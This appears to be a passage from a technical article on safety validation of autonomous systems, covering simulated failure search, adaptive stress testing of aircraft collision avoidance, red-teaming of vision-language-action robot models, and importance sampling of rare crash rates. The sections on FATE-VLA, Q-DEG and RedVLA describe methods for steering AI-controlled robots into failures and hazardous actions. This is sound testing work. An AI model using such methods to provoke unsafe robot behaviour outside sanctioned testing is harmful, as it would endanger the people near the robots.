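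A share of crashes is also hard to interpret without the matching share of driving. If 1% of driving takes place near roadworks or earlier incidents, and 5% of crashes happen there, the crash rate is about five times as high as elsewhere. Abdel-Aty and Ding do not have the mileage data to calculate this rate. But only 1.3% of the human drivers' crashes happened in such places, so automated vehicles may have particular trouble with disrupted roads, unless they drive there more often than human drivers do.

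The evidence on light is mixed. Abdel-Aty and Ding matched 548 crashes of self-driving vehicles with human crashes at similar places and times. They report an odds ratio of 5.25 for dawn and dusk, meaning these conditions were over-represented among the self-driving crashes. In the full data, however, dawn and dusk account for 3.5% of automated-vehicle crashes and 4.9% of human ones. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving* cites another study, in which self-driving test cars performed poorly in low light and complex traffic.

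Even a sound 90% figure would describe the number of crashes, not their severity. In Abdel-Aty and Ding's data, 94% of crashes caused no injury or only a minor one, which leaves about 126 that were worse. About 143 crashes fall outside the "ordinary" 93%, so every serious crash could have happened in unusual conditions without changing that 93%. That is very unlikely, but it shows how little the figure reveals about severe crashes. Earlier data have the same limitation. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, which covers 2014 to 2017, found that 60% of crashes were low impacts, at relative speeds below 10 mph.

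Studies based on accident reports can also miss extreme failures. If a late approval sent the delivery robot out in front of a car, the report would probably record a sunny day, a dry road and no roadworks. A study using such reports would then count this extreme failure as a crash in ordinary conditions.

The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because Liu and colleagues propose two tests. One, much like a human driving test, covers basic skills such as following another car and reacting when one cuts in. The other looks for "unknown unsafe" events in simulated traffic. It makes sense to run the basic test first, because a search for failures tends to find the easiest ones. Software that crashes every 330 miles, as Autoware did in the Michigan simulations, would produce so many ordinary crashes that the search might never find the late approval.

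## Searching in simulation for conditions that cause failure

Hazard analysis can show that a late approval might send the delivery robot out in front of a car, but not how late the approval has to be or whether hot motors would increase the danger. Testers can find out in a simulator, where they can run the same crossing thousands of times under different conditions without endangering anyone. If they pick the conditions at random, most runs will end without a failure. Failure search, which the technical literature calls falsification, uses the result of each run to choose the next, so the tests move towards conditions in which the system fails.

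*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides the work into finding any failure, finding the likeliest failure, and estimating how probable failure is. The last task needs different methods from the first two. "Black box" means that the testers need only the system's inputs and outputs. The alternative is formal verification, in which a computer proves mathematically that no failure is possible, but this is rarely feasible for a large neural network in a complicated environment. Failure search works on much larger systems but cannot prove that no failures remain.

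### From a safety rule to a score

The search starts from a safety rule, such as "no car may reach the robot while it is on the road". A run either breaks this rule or doesn't, which gives the search little to go on, because a crossing with 30 metres to spare and one with half a metre to spare both pass. Testers therefore turn the rule into a score that falls as the system gets closer to failure. For collisions, the usual choice is the smallest distance during the run:

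score = min<sub>*t*</sub> *d*(*t*)

Here *d*(*t*) is the distance along the road between the robot and the car at time *t*, counted only while the robot is on the road. A score of zero means a collision.

Suppose a car is 100 metres away and travelling at a constant 50 km/h when the operator approves the crossing. It reaches the robot's path after 7.2 seconds. An optimiser, a program that looks for the lowest score, can vary the delay in the approval and the robot's speed. Researchers call such changes disturbances.

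| Run | Approval delay | Robot speed | Robot is across after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.5 m/s | 5 s | 31 m |
| 2 | 1 s | 1.5 m/s | 6 s | 17 m |
| 3 | none | 1.2 m/s | 6.25 s | 13 m |
| 4 | 1 s | 1.2 m/s | 7.25 s | 0 m |

Runs 2 and 3 each change one condition from run 1. Run 3 has the lower score, so the optimiser continues from there, adds the delay and finds a collision. Neither disturbance causes a collision alone. An analyst who tested the late approval and the slow motors as separate hazards might have found nothing wrong.

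A real search may have hundreds of variables, and taking small steps can leave it stuck where every small change raises the score, even though a failure exists elsewhere. Many methods therefore restart from new points or follow several candidates at once.

Some rules combine several conditions. Two aircraft have a near mid-air collision if they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. With *h* and *v* for the two distances in feet, the score is:

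score = min<sub>*t*</sub> max(*h* − 500, *v* − 100)

The score is negative only if the horizontal and vertical distances between the aircraft are both too small at once. Corso and colleagues warn that the variable with larger values can dominate such a score. For example, when the aircraft are 5,000 feet apart horizontally, the score at that moment is 4,500 whether they are level or 1,000 feet apart in height, so it can't guide the search on height until they are close horizontally. Rescaling the variables helps, but testers have to know roughly what range each one covers.

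A search can find only violations of the rule it was given, so a search for collisions would miss the robot that hands uncut blueberries to an infant. Many searches also end each run at the first collision, so they would have stopped before the robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian underneath.

### Adaptive stress testing

An optimiser that controls the traffic can nearly always cause a crash, for example by making an oncoming car swerve into the tested car's lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid that crash, so the developer learns nothing about the software from it. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem by searching for the most likely failure rather than any failure.

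Let *s*<sub>*t*</sub> be the state of the simulation at step *t* and *x*<sub>*t*</sub> the disturbance at that step, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's change of direction. A probability model, based on data or expert judgement, gives the likelihood *p*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>) of each disturbance in each state. Adaptive stress testing then solves this problem:

maximise *p*(*x*<sub>0</sub> | *s*<sub>0</sub>) × *p*(*x*<sub>1</sub> | *s*<sub>1</sub>) × … × *p*(*x*<sub>*T*−1</sub> | *s*<sub>*T*−1</sub>), subject to *s*<sub>*T*</sub> being a failure

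The product is the likelihood of the whole sequence of disturbances, and the condition excludes every sequence that ends safely.

Lee and colleagues solve it with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the largest total reward. Developers often train a robot this way. Here the learning program controls the robot's surroundings, while the system under test stays fixed. At each step the program chooses a disturbance, the simulator advances, and the program receives a reward:

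- **During the run:** the logarithm of the disturbance's likelihood, log *p*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>).
- **At the end, after a failure:** a fixed bonus.
- **At the end, without a failure:** a penalty equal to the miss distance, meaning how far the run was from a failure.

The logarithms turn the product into a sum. Suppose one crash takes five mildly unusual movements by a pedestrian, each with a probability of 0.1. Another takes four ordinary movements, each with a probability of 0.9, and one leap with a probability of one in a million. The log rewards add up to −11.5 for the first crash and −14.2 for the second, so the program ranks the first higher, which is about 15 times as likely.

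If the bonus is large enough, the program first learns to cause a failure and then searches for a more likely one. It ignores how severe a failure is, so it will choose a minor scrape over a fatal collision if the scrape is more likely. This is a serious drawback when testers are looking for extreme failures, but they can get around it by defining failure more narrowly, for instance as an impact above 30 km/h.

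#### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X has since become the international standard. They received the prototypes as compiled programs and could not read their internal state, so they controlled the simulation by setting the seeds of its random-number generator. The same seed always produces the same random values, so replaying a list of seeds reproduces a run exactly.

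Their search method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of such lists. At each fork it takes the branch with the highest value of *Q* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*). *Q* is the average total reward of earlier runs through that branch, *N* is the number of visits to the fork, *n* is the number of times the search has taken the branch, and *c* is a constant. The second term is large for branches the search has rarely tried, which keeps the search from settling too early on the first promising branch.

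Each encounter began with two aircraft in positions drawn from a statistical model of American airspace built from radar data. The search controlled how the simulated pilots flew, but they always obeyed when ACAS X told them to climb or descend. They responded after five seconds to the first instruction and after three to later ones. The search ran 100 encounters 2,000 times each and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the encounters. In a separate comparison, random sampling with the same computing time found none.

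In one of these encounters, ACAS X instructed the higher of two aircraft to climb. The aircraft crossed in height during the five-second delay, so when the pilot obeyed, the aircraft climbed towards the other from below. The delay had made a sensible instruction harmful, much like a late approval for the delivery robot.

With three aircraft converging on one point, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Some came from a design flaw. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages, were told to hold the same climb rate and stayed at the same height. The developers already knew about this problem, and the search confirmed it. Testers hope to find failures like this because engineers can fix the cause.

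Other failures the search found were useless for that purpose. In some, two aircraft were flying level at different heights, and one suddenly dived or climbed toward the other just before they passed, too late for any instruction to help. Favoring likely failures reduces the problem of unavoidable ones but doesn't remove it, because the search returns the most likely failure from a given starting position even if every failure from there is absurd.

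These sudden manoeuvres were also less realistic than the probability model implied. The real system warns pilots about nearby traffic before it gives an instruction, but the simulator left those warnings out. More generally, a crash that depends on an error in the simulator earns the same reward as one that depends on a flaw in the aircraft, so the search can return either. People therefore have to examine the failures it finds and use physical tests to check whether the simulator is accurate for the important ones.

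#### A found failure has no frequency

The search could steer the pilots into a near-collision from 18% of the starting positions in the two-aircraft encounters. This figure doesn't measure how often real encounters end that way. Lee and colleagues also cite about six million ordinary simulations based on the same airspace model. A later prototype had a near-collision in 0.017% of them, about a thousandth of the search's figure.

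The likelihoods in the search don't give the missing frequency either. The encounter in which the aircraft crossed in height had a value of 5.3 × 10<sup>−18</sup>, but this is a probability density, so it doesn't mean that the encounter happens once in 190 quadrillion. The value would change if the model measured climb rates in metres instead of feet.

Even if the probabilities are accurate, the most likely single failure may not belong to the most common type. Suppose one type of crash can happen in only one way, with a probability of one in a million. Another type can happen in 1,000 different ways, each with a probability of one in 100 million. The search would return the first, although the second type is ten times as common. Estimating how often a system fails is a separate task that requires adding up the probabilities of all the ways it can fail.

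#### Comparing two versions

Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which one system fails and another doesn't. They ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side with the same random seeds. The reward rose when the system under test failed and fell when the other one did. They kept the ten best runs from each of 2,700 starting positions. ACAS X alone had a near-collision in 28 of these runs, from ten starting positions. When they reversed the roles, TCAS alone had a near-collision in 39 runs, from 22 starting positions.

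The same method could compare an update with the software it replaces by searching directly for situations that the old version handled and the new one does not. Even if the search finds none, the update may still contain a new flaw.

#### A pedestrian at a crossing

Some search methods miss more than others. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing on a road with a 25 mph limit. The car started 26 to 44 metres away at 8 to 14 metres a second, and the pedestrian started near the kerb at up to 2 metres a second. At each of up to 50 steps, the search set six numbers that controlled the surroundings, including the pedestrian's movement.

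Koren and Kochenderfer split the range of each of five starting conditions in two, which gave 32 combinations, and ran three search methods from the middle of each combination. Monte Carlo tree search found a collision in 21 of the 32, an older neural network in 29 and a newer one in 30. So at least nine of the 11 combinations where tree search found nothing did contain a collision. A developer who had used only tree search could easily have assumed they were safe.

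They then trained a single network on the whole range of starting conditions. It found collisions from 25 of the 32 middle points, and in all 32 combinations when it could start anywhere within each one. The second test was easier because it allowed more attempts, but it also found a likelier collision than any of the searches from the middle points. This suggests that searching from a few fixed starting points can miss likelier failures elsewhere in the range.

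The reward in this experiment roughly approximated likelihood with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a movement departs from the expected one, relative to how much such movements normally vary. Each step reduced the reward by this distance. Under a normal distribution, however, log-likelihood falls with the square of the distance. One deviation of ten units and ten deviations of one unit would reduce the reward equally, although the ten small deviations are far more likely. The failure that such a search ranks as most likely may therefore include an implausibly large deviation.

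For some systems, even a rough likelihood is hard to estimate. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, note that adaptive stress testing needs a probability model for everyone in the scene. In their motorway simulation, the search controlled the eight cars nearest the tested one, and each could brake, accelerate, change lane to either side or carry on. That makes 390,625 combinations at every step, and what one driver does depends on the others.

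In one study, people labeled moments in simulated drives as dangerous or not. A classifier trained on these labels was then used to reward the search for reaching dangerous moments. From one of two starting arrangements, the median share of time steps that broke a formal set of safe-driving rules was 32%, compared with 21% for a search that rewarded a simple measure of distance. The failures involved more dangerous driving, but the reward didn't include a likelihood term, so nothing kept the surrounding traffic realistic.

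### Looking for many different failures

Adaptive stress testing returns the best failure it can find, and the next best are often nearly the same. In the comparison with TCAS, the 28 failures of ACAS X came from only ten starting positions. Fixing the cause of one may fix them all, so the count of 28 can overstate how much the search found. Two newer approaches therefore take variety into account, and researchers have recently applied both to robots that run on vision-language-action models (VLAs).

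#### Surrogate-guided search

A surrogate is a small, fast model that predicts the result of a slow simulation. The search trains it on the runs completed so far, uses it to screen many possible scenes, and simulates only the most promising.

*FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to four VLAs that control a simulated robot arm. The task was to pick up one of seven objects, such as an apple, a spoon or a drinks can. The search varied the object, its position on the table and its orientation. A run counted as a failure if the robot did not grasp and lift the object.

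One version of the method scores each candidate scene as α*p* + (1 − α)*D*, where *p* is the predicted chance of failure and *D* is how different the scene is from earlier tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight α grows from near 0 to 0.85 as testing goes on. Suppose one scene has *p* = 0.9 and *D* = 0.1, and a second has *p* = 0.6 and *D* = 0.7. Halfway through, when α is 0.5, they score 0.50 and 0.65, so the search runs the second scene, which differs more from earlier tests. At the end, when α is 0.85, they score 0.78 and 0.62, so it runs the first, which has the higher predicted chance of failure.

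Kanwal and colleagues ran each method for 200 scenes per model and repeated this ten times. The table shows the percentage of scenes in which the robot failed, with the best surrogate-guided version in the last column.

| Model | Random scenes | Scenes chosen only to differ | Surrogate-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7 | 38.0 | 60.0 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 65.3 |
| π<sub>0</sub> | 54.0 | 55.5 | 73.7 |
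| OpenVLA | 95.3 | 95.7 | 97.5 |

The search improved most on random testing with GR00T-N1.6, where it raised the failure rate by 29.7 percentage points, or 83%. Kanwal and colleagues describe this as a fall in the model's success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%. But the robot was the same in both tests and only the scenes were harder, so neither figure measures how often it would fail in a real kitchen.

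The variety of failures increased much less. For GR00T-N1.6, the share of the workspace covered by failing runs rose from 78% to 83%, and random testing had already made the robot fail with nearly every object. Most of the extra failures probably resembled ones that random testing would have found.

These failures were not extreme either, because failing to lift a sponge harms nobody and failures in a third of random scenes aren't rare. A perfect search could have found at most about three times as many failures as random testing did. The aircraft experiment was a harder test because random sampling found no failures there.

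#### Quality-diversity search

In quality-diversity search, the program sorts scenes into boxes by type and keeps the worst scene it has found for each box. The total to maximise is the sum of the highest failure rates in the boxes:

total = Σ<sub>boxes</sub> (highest failure rate in the box)

If a box holds a scene in which the robot fails 75% of the time, another scene with the same failure rate in that box adds nothing to the total score. A scene with a 50% failure rate adds 0.5 if its box was empty. Near-copies therefore don't raise the score, provided that the boxes separate failures that are really different.

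*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called Q-DEG, which defines the boxes by the VLA's internal activity. Q-DEG records the activity in a late layer of the network at the start of a run, compresses it to two numbers and uses them to place the scene in a grid of 100 by 100 boxes. Two scenes that look different to a person but produce similar activity end up in the same box. The two numbers keep only about half of the variation, so some scenes that produce different activity probably share a box too.

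The search varied 25 numbers that set the positions of the objects, the camera and the light, and the colours of the table and of reflections. The robot had to pick up an object and place it somewhere, and it failed if it did not complete the task. If the instruction was to pick up the bowl next to the plate and a new scene separated them, the program moved them back together so that the instruction still made sense.

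Zhao and colleagues ran each scene four times and gave it a score of zero if all four runs failed. This rule excludes impossible tasks, and it suited their plan to retrain the model on its own successes. But it also discards some of the worst failures. A robot that fails a possible task 90% of the time has a 66% chance (0.9<sup>4</sup>) of failing all four runs, so the search will ignore about two-thirds of such scenes.

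On three VLAs, with 3,200 runs per method, Q-DEG found more varied scenes than a search that only maximised failures. On two of the models, that search found about as many scenes as Q-DEG, but its scenes clustered around a few arrangements. On the strongest model, π<sub>0.5</sub>, Q-DEG also found more scenes, perhaps because an unusual scene can lead the search to others. Spreading the scenes evenly over the whole range worked badly. The weaker models failed in nearly all of those scenes, and on one model no scene passed the four-run rule.

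Zhao and colleagues then retrained each model on its successful runs in the scenes Q-DEG had found. They set aside a fifth of the scenes for testing. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Standard tasks, before and after | Q-DEG test scenes, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| π<sub>0</sub>-FAST | 96.8 → 89.6 | 54.8 → 56.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2 → 93.8 | 47.2 → 69.1 |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 98.4 → 95.6 | 38.0 → 81.8 |

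A model that succeeds on 98% of the standard tasks can evidently still fail most of the time after modest changes to the scene. Retraining helped π<sub>0.5</sub> a great deal, but it did π<sub>0</sub>-FAST more harm than good, since that model lost seven points on the standard tasks and gained one on the difficult scenes.

Zhao and colleagues also tried retrained models on a real robot arm, which had to move its gripper to the correct bowl within three minutes. In 20 trials per task, the model retrained with Q-DEG reached the bowl more consistently than the others, which often went to the wrong place. This is evidence that the retraining also helps on a real robot, but not that the failures found in simulation happen there too, because nobody recreated those scenes with the real arm.

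### Searching for harm instead of failed tasks

A robot can complete its task and still do something dangerous on the way. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched six VLAs for this kind of failure. They added one hazardous object to a scene that the robot could normally handle and left the instruction unchanged. They counted a safety violation, such as picking up a knife or knocking something over, as a failure whether or not the robot finished the task. Some violations happened in a single moment, some built up through repeated contact, and others required two events in a particular order.

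The search first records how the arm moves in the normal scene, then places the object where the arm passes, grasps or moves back and forth. If this causes no violation, the search finds the point where the gripper came closest to the object and moves the object one centimetre towards that point. It repeats this up to ten times. An object that starts six centimetres from the gripper's path will reach it after six adjustments if the path stays the same.

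The program rejects a new position if objects would overlap or the scene would collapse. Without this check, a physics simulator may throw overlapping objects apart and record a violation that could never happen on a real table. The check doesn't catch subtler simulator errors, such as a wrong value for friction.

The search caused a violation in 64.9% of attempts with OpenVLA and 95.5% with π<sub>0.5</sub>, averaged over ten groups of scenes. But each attempt allowed up to ten adjustments and stopped at the first violation, so some violations may have happened by chance. When Zhang and colleagues replayed the finished scenes once on the same model, the violation recurred in 46% to 71% of runs, depending on the model. The violation rate was already 39% to 57% before any adjustment, so much of the danger came from the initial placement.

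Robots that completed more of the normal tasks also tended to commit more safety violations during the search. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, completed 97.1% of the normal tasks, compared with 76.5% for the original, but the search provoked violations in 90.5% of attempts, compared with 64.9% for the original. This is probably because a less capable robot often never reaches the hazard. Developers should therefore repeat the safety search after making a robot more capable, because the old results may no longer hold.

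Zhang and colleagues tried to exclude unavoidable failures by checking that the task was still possible after placing the hazardous object. They assumed that moving the object slightly afterwards would not change this. In one of the ten groups, however, none of the six models ever completed the task. Zhang and colleagues say the robots turned to the hazardous object instead of the one they were meant to handle. They may be right, but a demonstration by a person or another program would be better evidence that a safe solution existed.

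The testers also set up three tasks on real robot arms, with a knife on top of the target object or cups in the arm's path. The robots grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task, so the behaviour is not just a product of the simulator. But the testers placed these hazards deliberately, so the experiment does not measure how often a robot would encounter them in someone's kitchen.

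## Estimating in simulation how often severe failures would occur

A failure search can show that a late approval sends the delivery robot into the path of a car. Before releasing the robot, the developer also needs to know how often that would happen. The developer could simulate trips in which every condition is as common as in real life and count the severe failures, but this takes too long when failures are rare. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in a billion to within 10% takes about 100 billion runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses the 3/*n* rule to calculate that just showing the rate is no higher than one in a billion takes three billion runs without a failure. At one second per run, those three billion runs would take one computer 95 years.

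Importance sampling needs far fewer runs. Testers make the dangerous conditions much more common in the simulation than in reality, then count each resulting failure as less than one failure to correct for this.

### Deriving the weights

Let *x* stand for everything that varies in a simulated trip, and let *p*(*x*) be its probability in real life. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the trip ends in a severe failure and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is then:

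rate = Σ *p*(*x*) *f*(*x*)

The testers draw their trips from a different distribution, *q*(*x*). Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves the rate unchanged:

rate = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*)

This is the average of *w*(*x*) *f*(*x*) over trips drawn from *q*, where *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) is the importance weight. After *n* simulated trips, the testers can therefore estimate the rate as:

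estimate = (1/*n*) Σ *w*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) *f*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)

The estimate is right on average if *q* gives some chance to every trip that could happen in reality and end in failure.

Suppose an approval arrives late on 1 trip in 10,000, and a car hits the robot on 5% of those trips. The true rate is 5 collisions per million trips, but the testers know only how often approvals are late. In 1,000 ordinary simulated trips they would probably not see a single late approval. Instead they make the approval late on half of the 1,000 trips, and about 25 of those 500 trips end in a collision. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so:

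estimate = 25 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.000005, or 5 per million trips

With 25 failures, the typical random error is about 20%. Ordinary simulation would need about five million trips, 5,000 times as many, for the same precision.

The ideal *q* would contain only trips that end in failure, in proportion to how likely they are in real life. Every weight would then equal the true failure rate, so a single run would give the exact answer. But constructing this distribution requires already knowing the failure rate, so practical methods only approximate it.

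### When the robot has a second, unknown failure

Suppose the robot also has a fault that nobody suspects. On 1 ordinary trip in 10,000, it mistakes a wet road for pavement and stops in front of a car. This adds 100 collisions per million trips, so the true rate is 105.

The test includes 500 ordinary trips, and there is about a 95% chance (e<sup>−0.05</sup>) that none of them reveals the fault. If one does, that collision has a weight of about 2 (0.9999/0.5), which adds 2,000 per million to the estimate.

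| Wet-road collisions in the test | Chance | Estimate per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 5 |
| One | 4.8% | 2,005 |
| Two or more | 0.1% | 4,005 or more |
| Average over many tests | | 105 |

The average estimate across tests is exactly right, but no single test comes close to it. In about 95% of tests, the estimate is 21 times too low. The usual calculation of random error doesn't reveal this because it uses only the failures that occurred, so the testers would report about 5 collisions per million, give or take 1.

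### Mixing in normal conditions

If the testers had made the approval late on every trip, the wet-road fault could never have appeared, however many trips they simulated. The usual safeguard is a defensive mixture, which Corso and colleagues trace to a 1995 paper by Hesterberg. Testers draw a share α of the trips from a dangerous distribution *s* and the rest from normal conditions:

*q*(*x*) = α *s*(*x*) + (1 − α) *p*(*x*)

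Since *q*(*x*) is never less than (1 − α) *p*(*x*), no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). In the robot test, α is one half, which caps the weights at 2. If only 1% of the trips were ordinary, the cap would be 100. A single wet-road collision among 1,000 trips would then put the robot's estimated crash rate at one trip in ten.

The mixture limits how much one surprising run can distort the estimate, but it doesn't make unknown failures easier to find. For a 95% chance of seeing the wet-road fault at least once, the testers need 30,000 ordinary trips, the same number as without importance sampling. They can probably simulate that many, but a fault that occurs in 1 ordinary trip in 100 million would require 300 million ordinary trips.

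A mathematical proof could in principle replace simulations of the ordinary trips. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers a program that has been proved correct except in a small region of its inputs, so only that region needs sampling. If someone could prove that the robot can fail only when an approval is late, showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take 300,000 failure-free runs with late approvals instead of three billion runs of all kinds. Such a proof is rarely feasible for a robot that relies on a large neural network.

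### Adapting the test as it runs

The robot test changes one condition, but a realistic simulation changes something at every step. The weight of a run is then the product of the ratios *p*/*q* at all its steps, so small differences compound. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of about 13,800, while a ratio of 0.9 gives about 0.00003. A few runs with very large weights can determine most of the estimate. Importance sampling therefore works poorly when a scene has many variables, unless the testers choose *q* very well.

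Adaptive methods use earlier runs to improve *q*. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, train a neural network that takes the current state of the simulation and gives a probability distribution for the next disturbance. The network can therefore learn to push a pedestrian towards the road only when a car is coming. Training repeats three steps:

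1. The program simulates a batch of runs with disturbances drawn from the network.
2. It compares each new run with one it has kept. It tends to keep the new run if that run is likely in real life, ends in or near failure, and is one that the network still produces too rarely.
3. It trains the network to make the kept runs more probable.

The network also learns from near-failures because actual failures alone are too scarce at the start. The final estimate uses all the runs with their weights.

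Delecki and colleagues tried this on four simulated systems: a pendulum that a controller balances upright, a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and a system that pulls an F-16 fighter out of a dive. They made ten estimates with each method, using 50,000 runs per estimate. The table gives the average size of the error.

| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Ordinary sampling | Cross-entropy method | Delecki and colleagues' method |
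|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The cross-entropy method is an older adaptive method, used here in a version that ignores the state of the simulation. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, but in the experiment the method learned to push it in only one direction. It therefore missed one kind of fall and underestimated the probability of failure by about 54%. Its ten estimates agreed closely, so repeating the estimate to check it would have made a tester more confident in a wrong answer.

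Delecki and colleagues' method found both falls. With the F-16, it learned to distort the measured roll angle just before the aircraft was due to pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre. Its results, averaged over the ten estimates, were within 2% to 6% of the reference values. The reference values are themselves uncertain by about 4% to 7%, because the ten million ordinary runs used to calculate them contained only about 200 to 660 failures per system.

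This check was possible only because the failures were not extremely rare. At a failure rate of one in a billion, revealing a missed type of failure would take too many ordinary runs to be practical. Corso and colleagues suggest training several networks and combining their runs, so that each network can specialise in a different type of failure. This helps with types that at least one network discovers.

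### Finding, targeting and certifying

Even a good estimate can be too low by chance, so a safety case needs an upper limit that the true failure rate is unlikely to exceed. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) derive such a limit for importance sampling. A viable initial set is a range of starting conditions from which a machine should be able to stay safe. Engineers often calculate it from a simplified model, so some of these conditions may lead to failure in a more realistic simulation.

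DNV, which employs one of the paper's authors, describes the method as "find, target, certify". To find the failures, the program trains a surrogate that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. It mostly simulates conditions near the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe, and sometimes picks one at random in case it has missed a region. It then draws a shape around the predicted failures and targets that region with a defensive mixture. Finally, it calculates the upper limit:

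limit = estimate + √(2*V* ln(2/β) / *n*) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(*n* − 1)(1 − α))

Here *V* is the variance of the weighted results, and 1 − β is the confidence level. The second term accounts for random variation in the results. The third accounts for rare failures with large weights that the test may have missed, so it grows with the cap on the weights.

In the first test, one car followed another and had to brake in time. The simplified model assumed braking at 8 metres per second squared, while the realistic one allowed only 3. About 0.85% of the supposedly safe starting conditions led to a collision within ten seconds, and nearly all of those that did were close to the edge of the set. With ten times as many runs, the gap between the limit and the true rate shrank to roughly a tenth of its original size, compared with about a third under ordinary sampling.

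The second test used a simulated four-rotor drone that had to stay between 0.92 and 1.5 metres high after its first second of flight. The surrogate missed some failures, so Dietrich and colleagues took only 15% of the runs from the targeted region. After a million runs, the limit was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for ordinary sampling. The true rate was about 1.37%.

Failures were common in both tests, at around one run in 100, but they are rare in the robot example. After 1,000 trips with 25 late-approval collisions and no others, the formula gives a 95% limit of 1.7% of trips, almost all of it from the third term. This limit is consistent with the true rate of 105 per million, unlike the estimate of 5 per million, but it is about 160 times the true rate and too high to justify releasing the robot.

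The 500 ordinary trips cannot rule out an unknown failure rate of up to 3/500, or 0.6%, so even a better formula could not give a much lower valid limit without an assumption about those trips. At 95% confidence, Dietrich and colleagues' limit also never falls below about 8.6/*n*, nearly three times the 3/*n* limit from an ordinary test of the same length with no failures. Importance sampling can therefore estimate the frequency of a known type of rare failure with relatively few runs, but guaranteeing that all failures together are rare still takes a very large number.

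### Crash rates for complete driving software

Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan used importance sampling to estimate a crash rate for whole trips in their Driving Intelligence Test. The test first needs realistic traffic, which they built from recordings of human driving. Such recordings contain too few crashes to show how people crash, so they made the simulated drivers err, for instance by briefly ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles. They then repeatedly adjusted how often each type of error occurred and reran the simulation until its crashes resembled real ones.

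The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan. This agreement comes at least partly from the tuning, so it is weak evidence that the traffic is realistic in other respects. A stronger test would be to tune the traffic to one city's crashes and check whether it predicts another city's.

To make dangerous events more common, the program calculates at each moment how likely each vehicle near the tested car is to cause a crash. It multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre the vehicle might make by the chance that the manoeuvre would cause a crash, then adds up the results. It makes dangerous manoeuvres more likely for the vehicle with the highest total and leaves the others unchanged. Because the tested software's reactions aren't known in advance, Liu and colleagues use a model of a human driver to predict the chance of a crash. The test therefore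 concentrates on situations that are dangerous for human drivers. If the software has a fault in a situation that a human would handle easily, that fault, like the robot's trouble with wet roads, may appear no more often than in normal traffic.

Autoware.Universe drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated test site and had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles. The simulation covered daytime driving in dry weather with a speed limit of 30 mph, and it gave the software the exact positions of everything around it. A real car also has to recognise what its sensors detect, and errors in doing so could cause crashes that this estimate leaves out.

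The test also revealed specific faults. On a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes changed its path to avoid an entering car and then got stuck, a problem its developers have since fixed. When it had right of way, it didn't yield to aggressive drivers until they were in its path. It also stopped in the middle of a junction for a car that was facing a red light, because its predictions didn't account for traffic lights.

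Importance sampling matters more for a car much safer than Autoware. At the human crash rate, it takes about 33 million miles to observe 100 crashes. *TeraSim*, which describes the simulator behind the test, uses dense reinforcement learning, a method that Feng and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023. A program learns when to make dangerous events more likely. According to *TeraSim*, this cuts the miles needed by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, which would reduce 33 million miles to between 330 and 33,000. The method reduces the miles needed to limit random error, but it can't correct errors caused by unrealistic traffic.

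#### Two estimates for the same software

*TeraSim* also gives an earlier crash rate for Autoware.

| | *TeraSim* | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated trips | about 6,000 | about 3,500 |
| Autoware crashes per thousand miles | 4.16 | 3.01 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 1.86 | 3.00 |
| Autoware's rate compared with the human rate | about 2,200 times | about 1,000 times |

Autoware's crash rate relative to humans is about half as high in the later paper, mostly because that paper's human benchmark is 61% higher. Measured against the later benchmark of 3.00 crashes per million miles, the earlier result would have been about 1,400 times the human rate. The remaining difference, a 28% lower crash rate, could come from newer software, different simulated traffic or chance. Both papers report 936 hours of computing on the same type of server, so they may share some runs.

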